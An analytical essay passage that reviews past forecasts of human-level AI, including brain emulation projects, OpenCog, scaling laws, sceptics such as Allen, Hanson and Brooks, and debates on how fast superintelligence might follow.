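Ed Yong reviewed the forecast on its tenth anniversary in *The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise* (*The Atlantic*, 2019). By 2015 Blue Brain had published a simulation of 30,000 rat neurons, which is less than two doublings in six years. Markram told Yong that he had never meant to build an artificial intelligence or pass a Turing test, and had wanted a test bed for experiments. That is hard to reconcile with his forecast of a talking hologram, and a faithful working copy of a human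 brain would be a human-level AI regardless of its purpose. He missed the forecast date whether or not he meant to build an AI.

Markram failed despite having a large project. In 2013 the European Union chose his Human Brain Project as one of two flagship research programmes and promised it €1 billion. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that it eventually received €607 million and involved around 500 scientists. Markram again said that the project could simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. In 2014 he and two fellow executives cut much of the research on cognition, and 18 laboratories left. An open letter criticising the project's science and management gathered more than 800 signatures, according to Scientific American, and in 2015 the board removed the three executives from control. The project then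 turned mainly to building databases and software for other neuroscientists.

When the Human Brain Project ended in September 2023, it had produced detailed maps of about 200 brain regions and a model of around 5 million neurons in part of the hippocampus, an area important for memory. It had also built EBRAINS, an online collection of data and simulation tools, and its scientists were testing personalised brain models in a trial with 356 epilepsy patients. Nobody had simulated a whole human brain, and Yves Frégnac, a member of the project, said, "I see bits of the brain."

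Markram blamed political resistance for slowing him down. It probably did, but brain projects elsewhere have not produced a working copy of a mammal's brain either. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay gave Yong a better explanation. Researchers would have to understand the brain very well to build an accurate simulation, so they can't rely on the simulation to supply that understanding. Some of the project's scientists replied that weather forecasters successfully simulate the whole atmosphere from small-scale physics. But forecasters can measure the atmosphere, and nobody could take equivalent measurements throughout a human brain.

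The date itself is also doubtful. Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist outside the project, doubted that it would have won its funding without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". A forecast is less credible when it helps to raise money, particularly if the forecaster had recently thought that the work might take longer than a lifetime.

### What a copy of the brain requires

A much more careful study, *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), had appeared a year before Markram's talk. It drew on a 2007 workshop of neuroscientists and computing experts in Oxford, and distinguished a simulation, which reproduces what a system does, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of that behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood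 memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably invent one, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would recall the memory or report that it had none.

Sandberg and Bostrom listed three requirements:

- **Scanning.** Technicians preserve a dead brain, cut it into very thin slices and photograph every slice, finely enough to show the thinnest nerve fibres. The workshop's consensus was a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.
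- **Interpretation.** Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds its connections (synapses) and works out from the images how each part behaves.
- **Simulation.** A computer runs the resulting model, together with a simpler model of a body and its surroundings.

Brain emulation requires knowing how the brain's small parts work and fit together, but not how intelligence arises from neurons. It assumes that details below some level make no important difference. If emulation has to model individual molecules, it is hopeless for the foreseeable future.

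The roadmap described eleven levels of detail, and most workshop participants thought the right one was between the fourth and the sixth. For each level, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated a range of dates for when a given sum would buy enough computing power to run an emulation of a human brain in real time. The earlier date assumes that computing power per dollar grows tenfold every 3.7 years, as it had for supercomputers, and the later date assumes 6.4 years, as for ordinary computers.

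| Level of detail | Calculations per second | Affordable for $1 million | Affordable for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Neurons that fire, and their connections | 10^18 | 2019–2042 | 2008–2023 |
| 5. Electrical activity within each neuron | 10^22 | 2033–2068 | 2022–2049 |
| 6. Chemicals within each neuron | 10^25 | 2044–2087 | 2033–2068 |
| 10. Single molecules | 10^43 | 2111–2201 | 2100–2182 |

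These are the dates at which the computing becomes affordable if its price keeps falling at the old rate, though people sometimes mistake them for predictions of when emulation will arrive. Sandberg and Bostrom's own rough forecast, which is still open, was that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if level 5 is detailed enough, with emulation of simple mammals one or two decades earlier.

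The computing dates can be checked, and those based on the slower assumption have been more accurate. The Frontier supercomputer, which cost about $600 million, passed 10^18 calculations per second in 2022, near the end of the range forecast for a billion-dollar project. A thousand of the 2025 graphics cards used earlier to test Kurzweil's forecast would cost about $1 million and perform 5.6 × 10^16 calculations per second at 32-bit precision, about one-eighteenth of what level 4 requires. If cards keep improving at the rate found in that test, doubling every 3.4 years, $1 million will buy enough speed in about 2039.

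### Why emulation fell behind

Sandberg and Bostrom thought computing power and money for large scanning facilities were the most likely bottlenecks. Computing has not been the main one so far. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers have already used clusters of graphics processors to run networks of simplified neurons that are nearly the size of a human brain. These networks aren't copies of anyone's brain, because nobody has the data to make a copy. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies the shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

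Researchers finished the wiring diagram of a roundworm, which has 302 neurons, in 1986. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes later maps of the adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, and of part of a mouse's visual cortex. The fly's is the largest complete brain map so far, and a human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons.

Brain simulations can be larger than brain maps because their builders fill the gaps with typical values. In November 2025 the Allen Institute and its Japanese partners presented a detailed model of the whole mouse cortex with nearly 10 million neurons, about a thousand times the size of the model in Markram's talk. The Allen Institute's *One of world’s most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes it as showing the cortex in a resting state. The computing is impressive, but the model does not emulate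 a particular mouse or do what a mouse does.

The second requirement, interpretation, accounts for much of the difficulty. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for mapping a mouse brain of 70 million neurons. Taking the pictures would occupy 20 electron microscopes for about five years and cost $200–300 million. Paying people to correct the software's tracing errors would cost another $7–21 billion, more than 20 times as much. Better software is bringing the price down. Zanichelli and colleagues put the total cost in recent work on young zebrafish at roughly $100 per neuron, compared with $16,500 for the worm. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion.

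Even a perfect wiring diagram leaves out a lot, because electron microscopes show where two neurons meet but little about the molecules that determine how strongly one affects the other. Researchers can try to fill this in by recording activity in a living brain, and their recording capacity has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. But no method has yet captured every electrical spike from nearly all the neurons of any animal at once.

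The worm provides the clearest test. It has only 302 neurons, and its wiring had been known for more than twenty years when Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that they saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate straight away. By 2025 models of the worm could reproduce some of its behaviours, but researchers still could not work out from its structure how its whole nervous system functions. This suggests that the size of the human brain is not the only obstacle to emulating it.

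In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom were better at identifying which work might go slowly than at predicting which requirement would cause the most trouble. They listed deducing function from scans among their main uncertainties, and warned that emulation-specific work had few commercial backers, whereas computers would improve anyway. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

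### Goertzel's offer

Ben Goertzel, who helped run the 2009 poll, planned to design a mind instead of copying one. In 2006 he gave a talk in Helsinki entitled "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)", which would put the singularity in 2016. He believed that a well-funded team with the right design could build a human-level AGI, which could then improve itself well beyond that level.

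The design became OpenCog, a free software project that Goertzel and his colleagues launched in 2008. Its programs shared a memory that stored concepts, the links between them and numbers for how likely each link was to hold. Several programs worked on this memory. One drew conclusions using probabilities, another evolved small programs by trial and selection, and a third directed the system's attention to whatever had recently been useful. Goertzel expected that when one program got stuck, another could help. If logical reasoning had too many possibilities to search, for example, a pattern found by another program might narrow them down. The system would begin by controlling an animal or child in a virtual world, and learn from experience as a toddler does.

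OpenCog produced virtual pets, some software for robots and many research papers, but nothing with the general abilities of a toddler. Goertzel's team has since been rebuilding it under the name Hyperon, and in 2024 he said that human-level AGI could plausibly arrive within three to eight years.

He defends the forecast by saying that the condition in his title was never met, which is true, since OpenCog always had a small staff and little money. The forecast was about what would happen with enough funding, so without that funding it can't be counted as either wrong or right. The useful question is whether the money would have made the difference.

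More money probably would not have made OpenCog succeed. Neural networks were also cheap when they made their breakthrough. Two graduate students and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, won the 2012 ImageNet contest, a public test, with a network trained on two $499 graphics cards, and investment followed. OpenCog had been running for four years by then and had no result of that kind to show investors. Goertzel's later company, SingularityNET, raised about $36 million in 2017 by selling digital tokens. Only part of that went into AGI research. That part was far less than the budgets of OpenAI or Google, but it was far more than the 2012 network had cost, and it brought no comparable advance.

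Cyc, another hand-designed system, also counts against the defence. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began it in 1984, and his staff spent decades typing in millions of common-sense facts and rules, with steady support from government and business. Cyc never became able to learn the rest by itself. OpenCog relied much more on learning, so the comparison is imperfect. Participants in Goertzel's own 2009 poll also doubted that more money would bring AGI much sooner.

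The developers of today's language models could show at each stage that a larger network did better than a smaller one, which gave investors some idea of what more money would achieve. Nobody had such evidence for OpenCog. This weakens the best defense of Goertzel, which is that language models would also look hopeless if nobody had spent billions on them.

### Yudkowsky's early dates and Hall's decade

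Eliezer Yudkowsky, now known for warning that superintelligence could kill everyone, began by trying to build it as soon as possible. In 2001, at 21, he wrote that the Singularity Institute, which he had helped to found the year before, would produce an AI that passed human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The institute planned to write a "seed AI", a program that understood its own code well enough to start an intelligence explosion, but never built one.

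Yudkowsky's forecast should count as part of his record, although he later told readers to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. He had abandoned those views well before the last of the predicted dates, and few people would like to be judged on what they believed at 21. But he reached the forecast by reasoning about how minds work, without a working program to test the reasoning on, and changing his mind doesn't make that method more reliable.

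J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who also wrote about nanotechnology, presented his forecast at a conference in Melbourne in November 2011. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, summarise it as a prediction that AIs would be replacing scientists and other thinking professions within a decade. By the end of 2021, DeepMind's AlphaFold could save biologists months of laboratory work on a single protein's shape, but they used it as a tool and it did not replace them. In 2026 AI can do much more of a scientist's work, but far from all of it. Hall's timing was wrong, though the idea of AI scientists seems less far-fetched now than it did in 2011.

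### The route that worked

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the network produces an output, the computer compares it with the right answer, and a standard procedure from calculus determines whether to raise or lower each weight to make the error slightly smaller. The computer repeats this over an enormous number of examples, without anyone programming in rules for what a dog looks like or how grammar works.

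The main ideas were already decades old in 2012. Hinton's team trained a network with about 60 million weights for less than a week on 1.2 million labelled photographs. It failed on about 15% of the test photographs. The best rival failed on 26%, which was only slightly better than the 2010 winner.

Text made much larger training sets possible. If the task is to predict the next word, any document supplies its own answers, so developers could use a large part of the internet without paying people to label it. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported a regular relationship between the amount of computing used in training, C, and the network's average prediction error, L:

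L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Each tenfold increase in computing therefore cuts the error by about 11%. These small improvements brought new abilities. GPT-3, released that year, could translate, answer questions and write simple programs, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. Companies now had a reason to expect results from spending more, and they did so. From 2024 they also made heavy use of reinforcement learning, rewarding models for correct answers to mathematical and programming problems.

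Both older plans required people to supply knowledge they did not have. Emulation needed an accurate description of the brain's small parts, and OpenCog needed a correct theory of how the large parts of a mind fit together. Training a network requires much less of either, because the procedure stores whatever proves useful in the weights, and even the developers understand only a little of what the weights contain. However, the computing and data cost a huge amount of money, which nobody could have paid in 2001.

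Few of the forecasters predicted this. Legg came closest, with his guess about layered models that generate sequences. Hans Moravec argued in 1998 that AI programs improve at about the rate at which researchers get faster computers, and that claim has held up very well. Kurzweil shared Moravec's confidence in hardware but expected the software to come from brain scans. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that AI might overtake emulation, although they thought progress towards emulation was easier to measure. Goertzel's design allowed for neural networks, mainly to handle perception. In 2001, Yudkowsky explicitly rejected the idea that general intelligence would appear if developers simply added enough data or computing power.

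Legg's supervisor, Marcus Hutter, came closest to forecasting language models. In 2006 he offered a prize for compressing a 100-megabyte extract from Wikipedia. A program that predicts text well can also compress it well, because it only has to store the places where its predictions fail. Hutter argued that predicting an encyclopedia very well would require understanding it. He didn't say when a program would do this, and the prize rules limited entrants to modest computers, which ruled out the very large networks that later proved him largely right.

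## Those who said it would take far longer

Many people thought dates such as 2029 and 2045 were far too early, and a few published their reasons. In October 2011, Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves predicted that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near. In 2012, the economist Robin Hanson calculated that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a long list of cautious predictions in 2018 and has graded them every year since.

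Judged only by dates, the sceptics are slightly ahead. By the method used earlier for Anna and Boris, a sceptic who had given human-level AI a 1% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 would be ahead of Legg by about 1.7 to 1. But this calculation ignores how much closer human-level AI has come. The sceptics' reasons are a better test, because many were claims about what AI researchers would have to do before they could build human-level AI.

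### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2011), published in MIT's *Technology Review*, Allen and Greaves disputed Kurzweil's date of 2045. Allen had founded the Allen Institute, so he knew how slowly brain mapping was going. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) breaks their argument into steps. Human-level AI needs the right software as well as fast computers. Developers could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three were unlikely to succeed by 2045.

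Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake. The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to make further progress, so their understanding doesn't accelerate the way computing does. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their claim that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more". They argued that copying a brain would not avoid this problem, just as a full diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate its flight, because the engineer also has to know how the parts work together. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats the bird comparison.

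Allen and Greaves were no more hopeful about building a mind from scratch. AI programs of the time were brittle, meaning they failed on questions outside their narrow subject. They wrote that a medical program might contain a huge amount of knowledge about the body and still be unable to work out that a tightrope walker must have good balance. They saw no exponential improvement in AI software and thought researchers would need to understand human thought deeply to write anything much better.

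Kurzweil answered a week later in *Kurzweil responds* (2011). He complained that his critics had cited only one of his essays, from 2001, and seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, which he had written partly to deal with such objections. His best argument was that the brain's design contains relatively little information. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, but it is so repetitive that he thought it would compress to about 50 million, with roughly half of that relating to the brain. Twenty-five million bytes can't specify 100 trillion connections one by one, so the brain must consist largely of repeated patterns, and learning must fill in the details.

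Today's language models show that a compact design plus a great deal of learning can produce something too complicated for anyone to understand. GPT-3's weights take up about 350 billion bytes at 16-bit precision, but a programmer using standard software libraries can write a basic version of the code that trains such a network in a few hundred lines. But this also undermines Kurzweil's own plan, because if most of the detail comes from learning, engineers need a good learning procedure more than a brain scan.

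The complexity brake has held up well as a claim about neuroscience, as the roundworm and Markram's project show. Allen and Greaves were wrong to think that it would also hold back AI. They considered the possibility of building AI from scratch, but assumed that this would require a theory of the mind. Developers built language models without such a theory, and these models have no trouble with the tightrope walker example.

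Each improvement in AI costs more than the last. Companies have so far been willing to pay, but if they stop, progress could slow long before 2045. AI Impacts points out that Allen and Greaves never measured how fast AI was improving or how far it had to go. Without both figures, they could not rule out any particular date by arguing that progress was slow. Their forecast of the end of the century could still prove right, but the reasoning behind it has mostly failed.

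### Whether software improves as fast as hardware

Kurzweil's second reply was about software. He cited a report by President Obama's science advisers, in a passage that *Algorithms Rule Performance* reproduces. A production-planning problem that would have taken a computer 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. The speedup from hardware had therefore doubled every 18 months, and the speedup from software every year.

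That example was unusually favourable. Katja Grace, who later ran the large expert surveys, looked at a wider range of problems in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), written for the institute that Yudkowsky had helped to found. She found that better algorithms had typically contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. Go programs had improved by about one handicap stone a year for three decades, with hardware responsible for around half of the gain. The largest number that computers had factored had grown by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades, though Grace could not separate the effect of algorithms from that of hardware there. Most of the gains were small and regular. Allen and Greaves's claim that software lagged far behind hardware was therefore doubtful even for the period before they wrote.

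That description has not fit neural networks since, because their software has improved faster than hardware. Researchers at OpenAI calculated in 2020 that matching the performance of the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest took 44 times less computing in 2019 than in 2012. For language models, Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. By comparison, the computing that a dollar buys on graphics cards took 21 months to double, even on the most generous count in the earlier test of Kurzweil's figures.

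The comparison favors software less than it seems to, for two reasons. First, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT argued in 2025 that much of the gain came from switching to the transformer, whose advantage over older networks grows with the size of the model. The same improvements help far less on small computers. Better software and bigger machines have depended on each other, so it makes little sense to separate their contributions. Second, these estimates measure how little computing developers need to reach an old level of performance, whereas Allen and Greaves were worried about abilities that no program had yet shown. More efficient training leaves more computing for a larger model, but it doesn't guarantee that the larger model will be able to do something new.

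### Hanson's poll and the wait of centuries

Hanson worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, before becoming an economist. In 2012 he went back to a conference on reasoning under uncertainty, a branch of AI he had known well, to see what had changed. The most impressive demonstration he saw was a system that wrote sentences describing short videos. Human judges considered 27% of the sentences true, and only 8% described something important in the video.

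Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, guessed that over the previous twenty years his branch of AI had moved 5% to 10% of the way from its starting point to human ability, without speeding up. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. Until 2017, he kept asking experts he met at talks and workshops the same question. He asked them to judge each field by its definition twenty years earlier, because researchers tend to redefine a field around whatever has gone well.

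The extrapolation is simple. If a field has covered a fraction f of the distance in 20 years and continues at the same speed, the remaining wait in years is

20 × (1 − f) / f

That gives 180 years for 10% and 380 years for 5%. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries. The table applies the formula to some answers from AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014).

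| Subfield | Expert and year | Covered in 20 years | Further wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 80 years |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | 180 years |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | 180 years |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 380 years |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | 380 years |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | under 1% | over 1,980 years |
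| Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | under 0.5% | over 3,980 years |

For language, the result was far off. Cardie's answer implied human-level ability in about 2093 and Kautz's implied 2196, but GPT-4 could write, translate and answer questions about as well as most people in 2023. Explanation has improved almost as much. A language model can explain a tax rule at whatever length the reader wants, though its account of how it reached its own answer may be false. Progress on analogies is less clear. Mitchell and Martha Lewis found in 2024 that language models did much worse than people when the puzzles used an unfamiliar alphabet.

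Kurzweil often used the Human Genome Project to show how such extrapolations go wrong. Halfway through the project, after about seven years, scientists had decoded only 1% of the genome, and critics predicted that the work would take centuries. But the amount decoded was doubling every year, and seven doublings turn 1% into more than 100%. Similarly, a field that has covered 5% of the distance could be only four or five doublings from the end.

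This can't be the whole explanation, because a field whose progress keeps doubling speeds up visibly, and nobody Hanson asked in 2012 had noticed any acceleration. The pace itself changed. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading AI systems doubled about every 20 months until around 2010 and about every six months after that. The experts were describing two decades of work on computers that were not powerful enough for the methods that later succeeded. Those methods then advanced many subfields at once.

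Four of the six people who answered the poll's question about acceleration in 2014 or later said that their field had sped up. Kautz and Legault dated the acceleration to the previous five years, and David Kelley, an expert on big data, to the previous two or three. Hanson added these remarks to his post but still extrapolated at a constant rate, and in a 2016 book he estimated that half of the subfields would take two to four centuries to reach human-level ability.

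The sample was also a problem. Open Philanthropy describes the respondents as "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress". The large 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers by Grace and her colleagues included a similar question about distance covered. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* ran the same kind of extrapolation on both sets of answers, counting from 2020. Hanson's implied a wait of 372 years and the larger survey's only 36, which points to 2056. That is close to 2061, the 50% date the same researchers gave when asked directly. However, the answers of respondents who had spent at least 20 years in their subfield implied 142 years. Experience of the slow decades seems to have made people more pessimistic, and in this case misled them.

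Before those results were available, Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, tried to explain why Hanson's answers clashed with the dates that experts usually gave. Hanson might have picked slow subfields or people who were hard to impress. Or people asked for a date might imagine the remaining steps, which usually makes them too optimistic, while people asked how far their field has come look at the actual record. The second explanation favours Hanson and was sensible at the time, but the record was a bad guide to what would happen once the computing changed.

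Hanson's extrapolation may yet prove right for some abilities. He argued that human-level AI needs most subfields to reach human level, so the slow ones matter more than the fast ones. Human-level AI as defined here doesn't require hands, but a machine that could replace a nurse or a plumber does, and on Dollar's estimate that machine is thousands of years away. That is surely too long, since Dollar himself had noticed that progress in robotic grasping was speeding up. Still, a sceptical forecast from 2012 would need less revision for grasping than for any other subfield.

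### Robots, and Rodney Brooks's scorecards

IEEE Spectrum devoted its June 2008 issue to the singularity and asked well-known scientists and engineers when it would happen. Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, answered that it never would, but in his comment he softened this to "at least for a long time". He could imagine machines that were intellectually more capable than people, but not ones that matched everything else evolution had produced, including the use of fingers. The psychologist Steven Pinker saw "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity" and added that sheer processing power was not "pixie dust" that solves every problem.

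Nobody can confirm a prediction of "never", and both men may turn out to be right. Pinker had a good point that imagining a future, such as one with jet packs and domed cities, is no evidence that it will come. But he was too dismissive of processing power, which has since solved a surprising number of problems. Moore's distinction between intellect and manual dexterity describes 2026 much better.

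Brooks, an MIT professor and co-founder of iRobot, which makes robot vacuum cleaners, wrote an essay for the same issue. He expected machines to eventually become as intelligent as people, though not in one sudden leap. He thought they would first need the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. AI now has the language and most of the object recognition, but no robot has the dexterity.

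On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In most of them he predicted that something would happen no earlier than a given year. The table shows some of his predictions about AI and robots, with their status as he described it in Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, and in a mid-2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

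| Prediction | Brooks's date | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Language models, in 2023 |
| Chatbot that keeps long-term context, in use | 2025 | Not achieved |
| Lab demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 or later | None |
| Robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door, in use | 2028 or later | No plausible demonstration |
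| Robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | 2028 or later | No reliable demonstration of even one task |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 or later | Waymo aiming for ten cities |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Open |
| Robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog | 2048 or later | Open |

In January 2026 Brooks judged that his predictions had held up well but had been "a little too optimistic" overall, though many readers had thought him very pessimistic in 2018. In his mid-2026 update he retired his long tables and left 19 predictions still to be judged, five of them about things he doesn't expect before 2050. He also marked seven predictions early, including the three in the table dated 2028 or later. Under the rule for open forecasts, judgment on those three should wait until the end of 2027, but he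 will very probably be right about all of them.

Like Kurzweil, Brooks grades his own predictions, and he too is sometimes generous. He counts language models as the next big thing "beyond deep learning", although he explains in the same scorecard that they are deep neural networks with many more layers. He deserves credit for the timing and for predicting that the key research had already been published, since the transformer paper came out in June 2017. But he admits he had no idea the breakthrough would be language models. He was arguably too hard on himself about chatbots, because some had been storing notes from earlier conversations since 2024.

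Whether Brooks's predictions about taxis are right depends heavily on what counts as driverless. He said in 2018 that no driverless service would take passengers between places of their own choosing, even within a limited part of one major US city, before 2032. Waymo has offered roughly that to the public in San Francisco since 2024. He reasonably objects that its cars still need help from remote staff. During a power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars came to about 7,000 dark traffic lights and sent so many requests for confirmation that some blocked junctions while they waited. However, Brooks now counts services with remote help as driverless for his 50-city prediction. If he applied the same definition to the 2032 prediction, he would have to mark it wrong.

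Predicting that something won't happen before a certain year is also fairly safe, because ambitious products are usually late. Brooks's predictions were still informative, since companies were promising much earlier dates when he made them. He also has a commercial interest, because his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots, which compete for customers and investors with the humanoid robots he criticises.

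The evidence supports Brooks on home robots, though. He says that the "homes" in humanoid demonstrations are film sets with wide, clear walkways and nobody else around, and that companies' plans for real homes rely on a person operating the robot remotely. One chief executive has claimed that humanoids will be in 10% of American households, or about 13 million homes, by 2030. If 10,000 homes had one at the end of 2026, the number would have to grow sixfold every year to reach 13 million by the end of 2030. Launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew by 38% a year over eight years, which Brooks considers exceptionally fast for a complex technology.

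### Jobs and uneven ability

Todd found that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and sceptics deserve some credit for that. Brooks explains this well. He thinks people wrongly assume that research ideas appear, hype spreads, companies deploy a technology and the wider economy changes all at the same speed. But slow deployment doesn't support Allen and Greaves, who doubted that the software would exist at all. Nor does it mean that the effects will stay small in the 2030s, because companies may still be working out how to use what they already have.

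Sceptics have also been right that AI's abilities would be uneven, as Marcus still argues. Brooks complains that a language model produces something that sounds like an answer, whether or not it is true. When he first used ChatGPT, to adapt a program for a new Apple chip, it gave him detailed instructions that relied on non-existent functions. By January 2026 he thought specialised coding assistants had made real progress, and he expected the important work of the next ten years to be on mechanisms for keeping language models' mistakes under control.

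The Riemann proof fits that prediction well, though on a larger scale than he seems to have had in mind. Lean could check Claude's work, much as programmers can test code by running it. No comparable check exists for whether a robot is lifting a frail person safely or whether a new test for AI systems is any good, and AI is still poor at both kinds of work.

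## How fast superintelligence was expected to follow

People who expected both human-level AI and superintelligence disagreed about takeoff speed, the time between the two. Kurzweil's dates put 16 years between human-level AI and the singularity, and the median respondent to Müller and Bostrom's poll thought the gap would probably be less than 30 years. Yudkowsky thought it might be weeks or hours.

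### The Yudkowsky–Hanson debate

Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued about this in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. By then Yudkowsky had dropped his early dates and didn't claim to know when the first self-improving AI would appear, but he did claim to know roughly what would happen next. An AI that improves its own design becomes a better designer, as Good had argued, whereas a scientist who finds a better way to do research still has the same brain.

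Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Each splitting atom caused an average of 1.0006 further splits, and the reaction doubled in strength about every two minutes. With an average of 0.9994, it would have died out. Yudkowsky expected self-improvement to have a similar threshold. Programmers would have to keep supplying ideas until the AI crossed it, after which the AI would continue without them. The first project to cross it could leave its rivals behind before they had time to copy its methods.

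Hanson based his forecast on economic history. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years in the foraging era, about every 1,000 years in the farming era, and about every 15 years in the industrial era. Each change of era had therefore sped up growth by a factor of roughly 60 to 250. If machines that could replace people brought another increase of that size, the world economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson's forecast is slow only in comparison with Yudkowsky's, though people often describe it as the slow one.

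The main dispute was whether one project could do this alone. Hanson thought useful ideas leak out and that even a leading group does better by trading with others than by making everything itself. He expected many firms and countries to speed up together, as they had when they industrialized. He also expected the machines to be brain emulations, which are still far from ready.

One of their test cases was Douglas Engelbart, whose California laboratory developed the computer mouse and an early form of hypertext in the 1960s. Engelbart deliberately built tools that would help his team build better tools. Hanson pointed out that the team never got far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky replied that the tools had improved only a small part of the work, because the engineers still had to do the thinking with the same brains. Both had a point. Engelbart's case is a useful comparison for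 2026, when researchers still use AI mostly as a tool but it also does some of the thinking.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about what makes a mind capable. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights into its design could produce a sudden jump in ability, while Hanson thought ability came mostly from a great many separate pieces of knowledge. Language models partly support both views. One fairly simple design handles an enormous range of tasks, but only after training on a vast amount of text.

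Yudkowsky restated his case in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which treated self-improvement as an investment problem. An AI can use its abilities to improve itself, and the speed of takeoff depends on the return. His main evidence was human evolution. Brains in the human line roughly tripled in size over a few million years, producing a species that could travel to the Moon. He inferred that the returns to a better brain had not fallen steeply as evolution approached human intelligence.

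Hanson had already offered another explanation in 2008, that people pulled ahead of other animals because they could share what they learned. People with brains of about modern size lived by foraging for more than 200,000 years before anyone farmed, which favours his explanation because it means a better brain alone did not bring rapid growth. Yudkowsky accepted that the historical evidence was hard to interpret. He proposed that both sides turn their views into precise models and discard any that conflicted with history.

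### Chalmers's steps and Legg's doubt

The philosopher David Chalmers laid out the argument in separate steps in *The Singularity* (2010). He wrote "AI" for a machine at human level, "AI+" for one beyond the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
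3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++.

Each premise holds only if nothing intervenes. Chalmers suggested "within centuries" for "before long" and "within decades" for "soon after". He chose these spans to be cautious and thought "within years" would also be reasonable for the later steps. He gave human-level AI a better than even chance of arriving before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it by 2040. Its arrival by 2040 now looks much more likely than it did when he wrote.

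The third premise depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail because of diminishing returns. If a 10% improvement in one machine allows only a 5% improvement in the next, then 2.5%, and so on, the machines keep improving but never become more than about 21% better than the first.

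Chalmers also described a faster version of the argument, which the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff had published in 1985. If machines as capable as people take two years to double the speed of computers, the same machines running on the new computers will need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. At that rate, infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. No real process could complete them all, but speeds could still rise a great deal before reaching a physical limit.

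He thought the most likely obstacle was that people, or the machines themselves, would choose not to continue. This emphasis was unusual in 2010, when most critics were asking whether anyone could build such machines.

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, and his colleague Anna Salamon made a more practical case in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012). They saw a "substantial chance" of human-level AI before 2100 and a good chance that an intelligence explosion would follow. They listed advantages that even a human-level machine would have over a person. For example, signals in nerve fibres travel at 75 metres per second at most, while signals in a computer can approach the speed of light, four million times faster. An AI could also be copied with everything it had learned, whereas a human expert takes decades to train. If the software was developed after computers had become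 cheap and plentiful, its owners could run very many copies at once.

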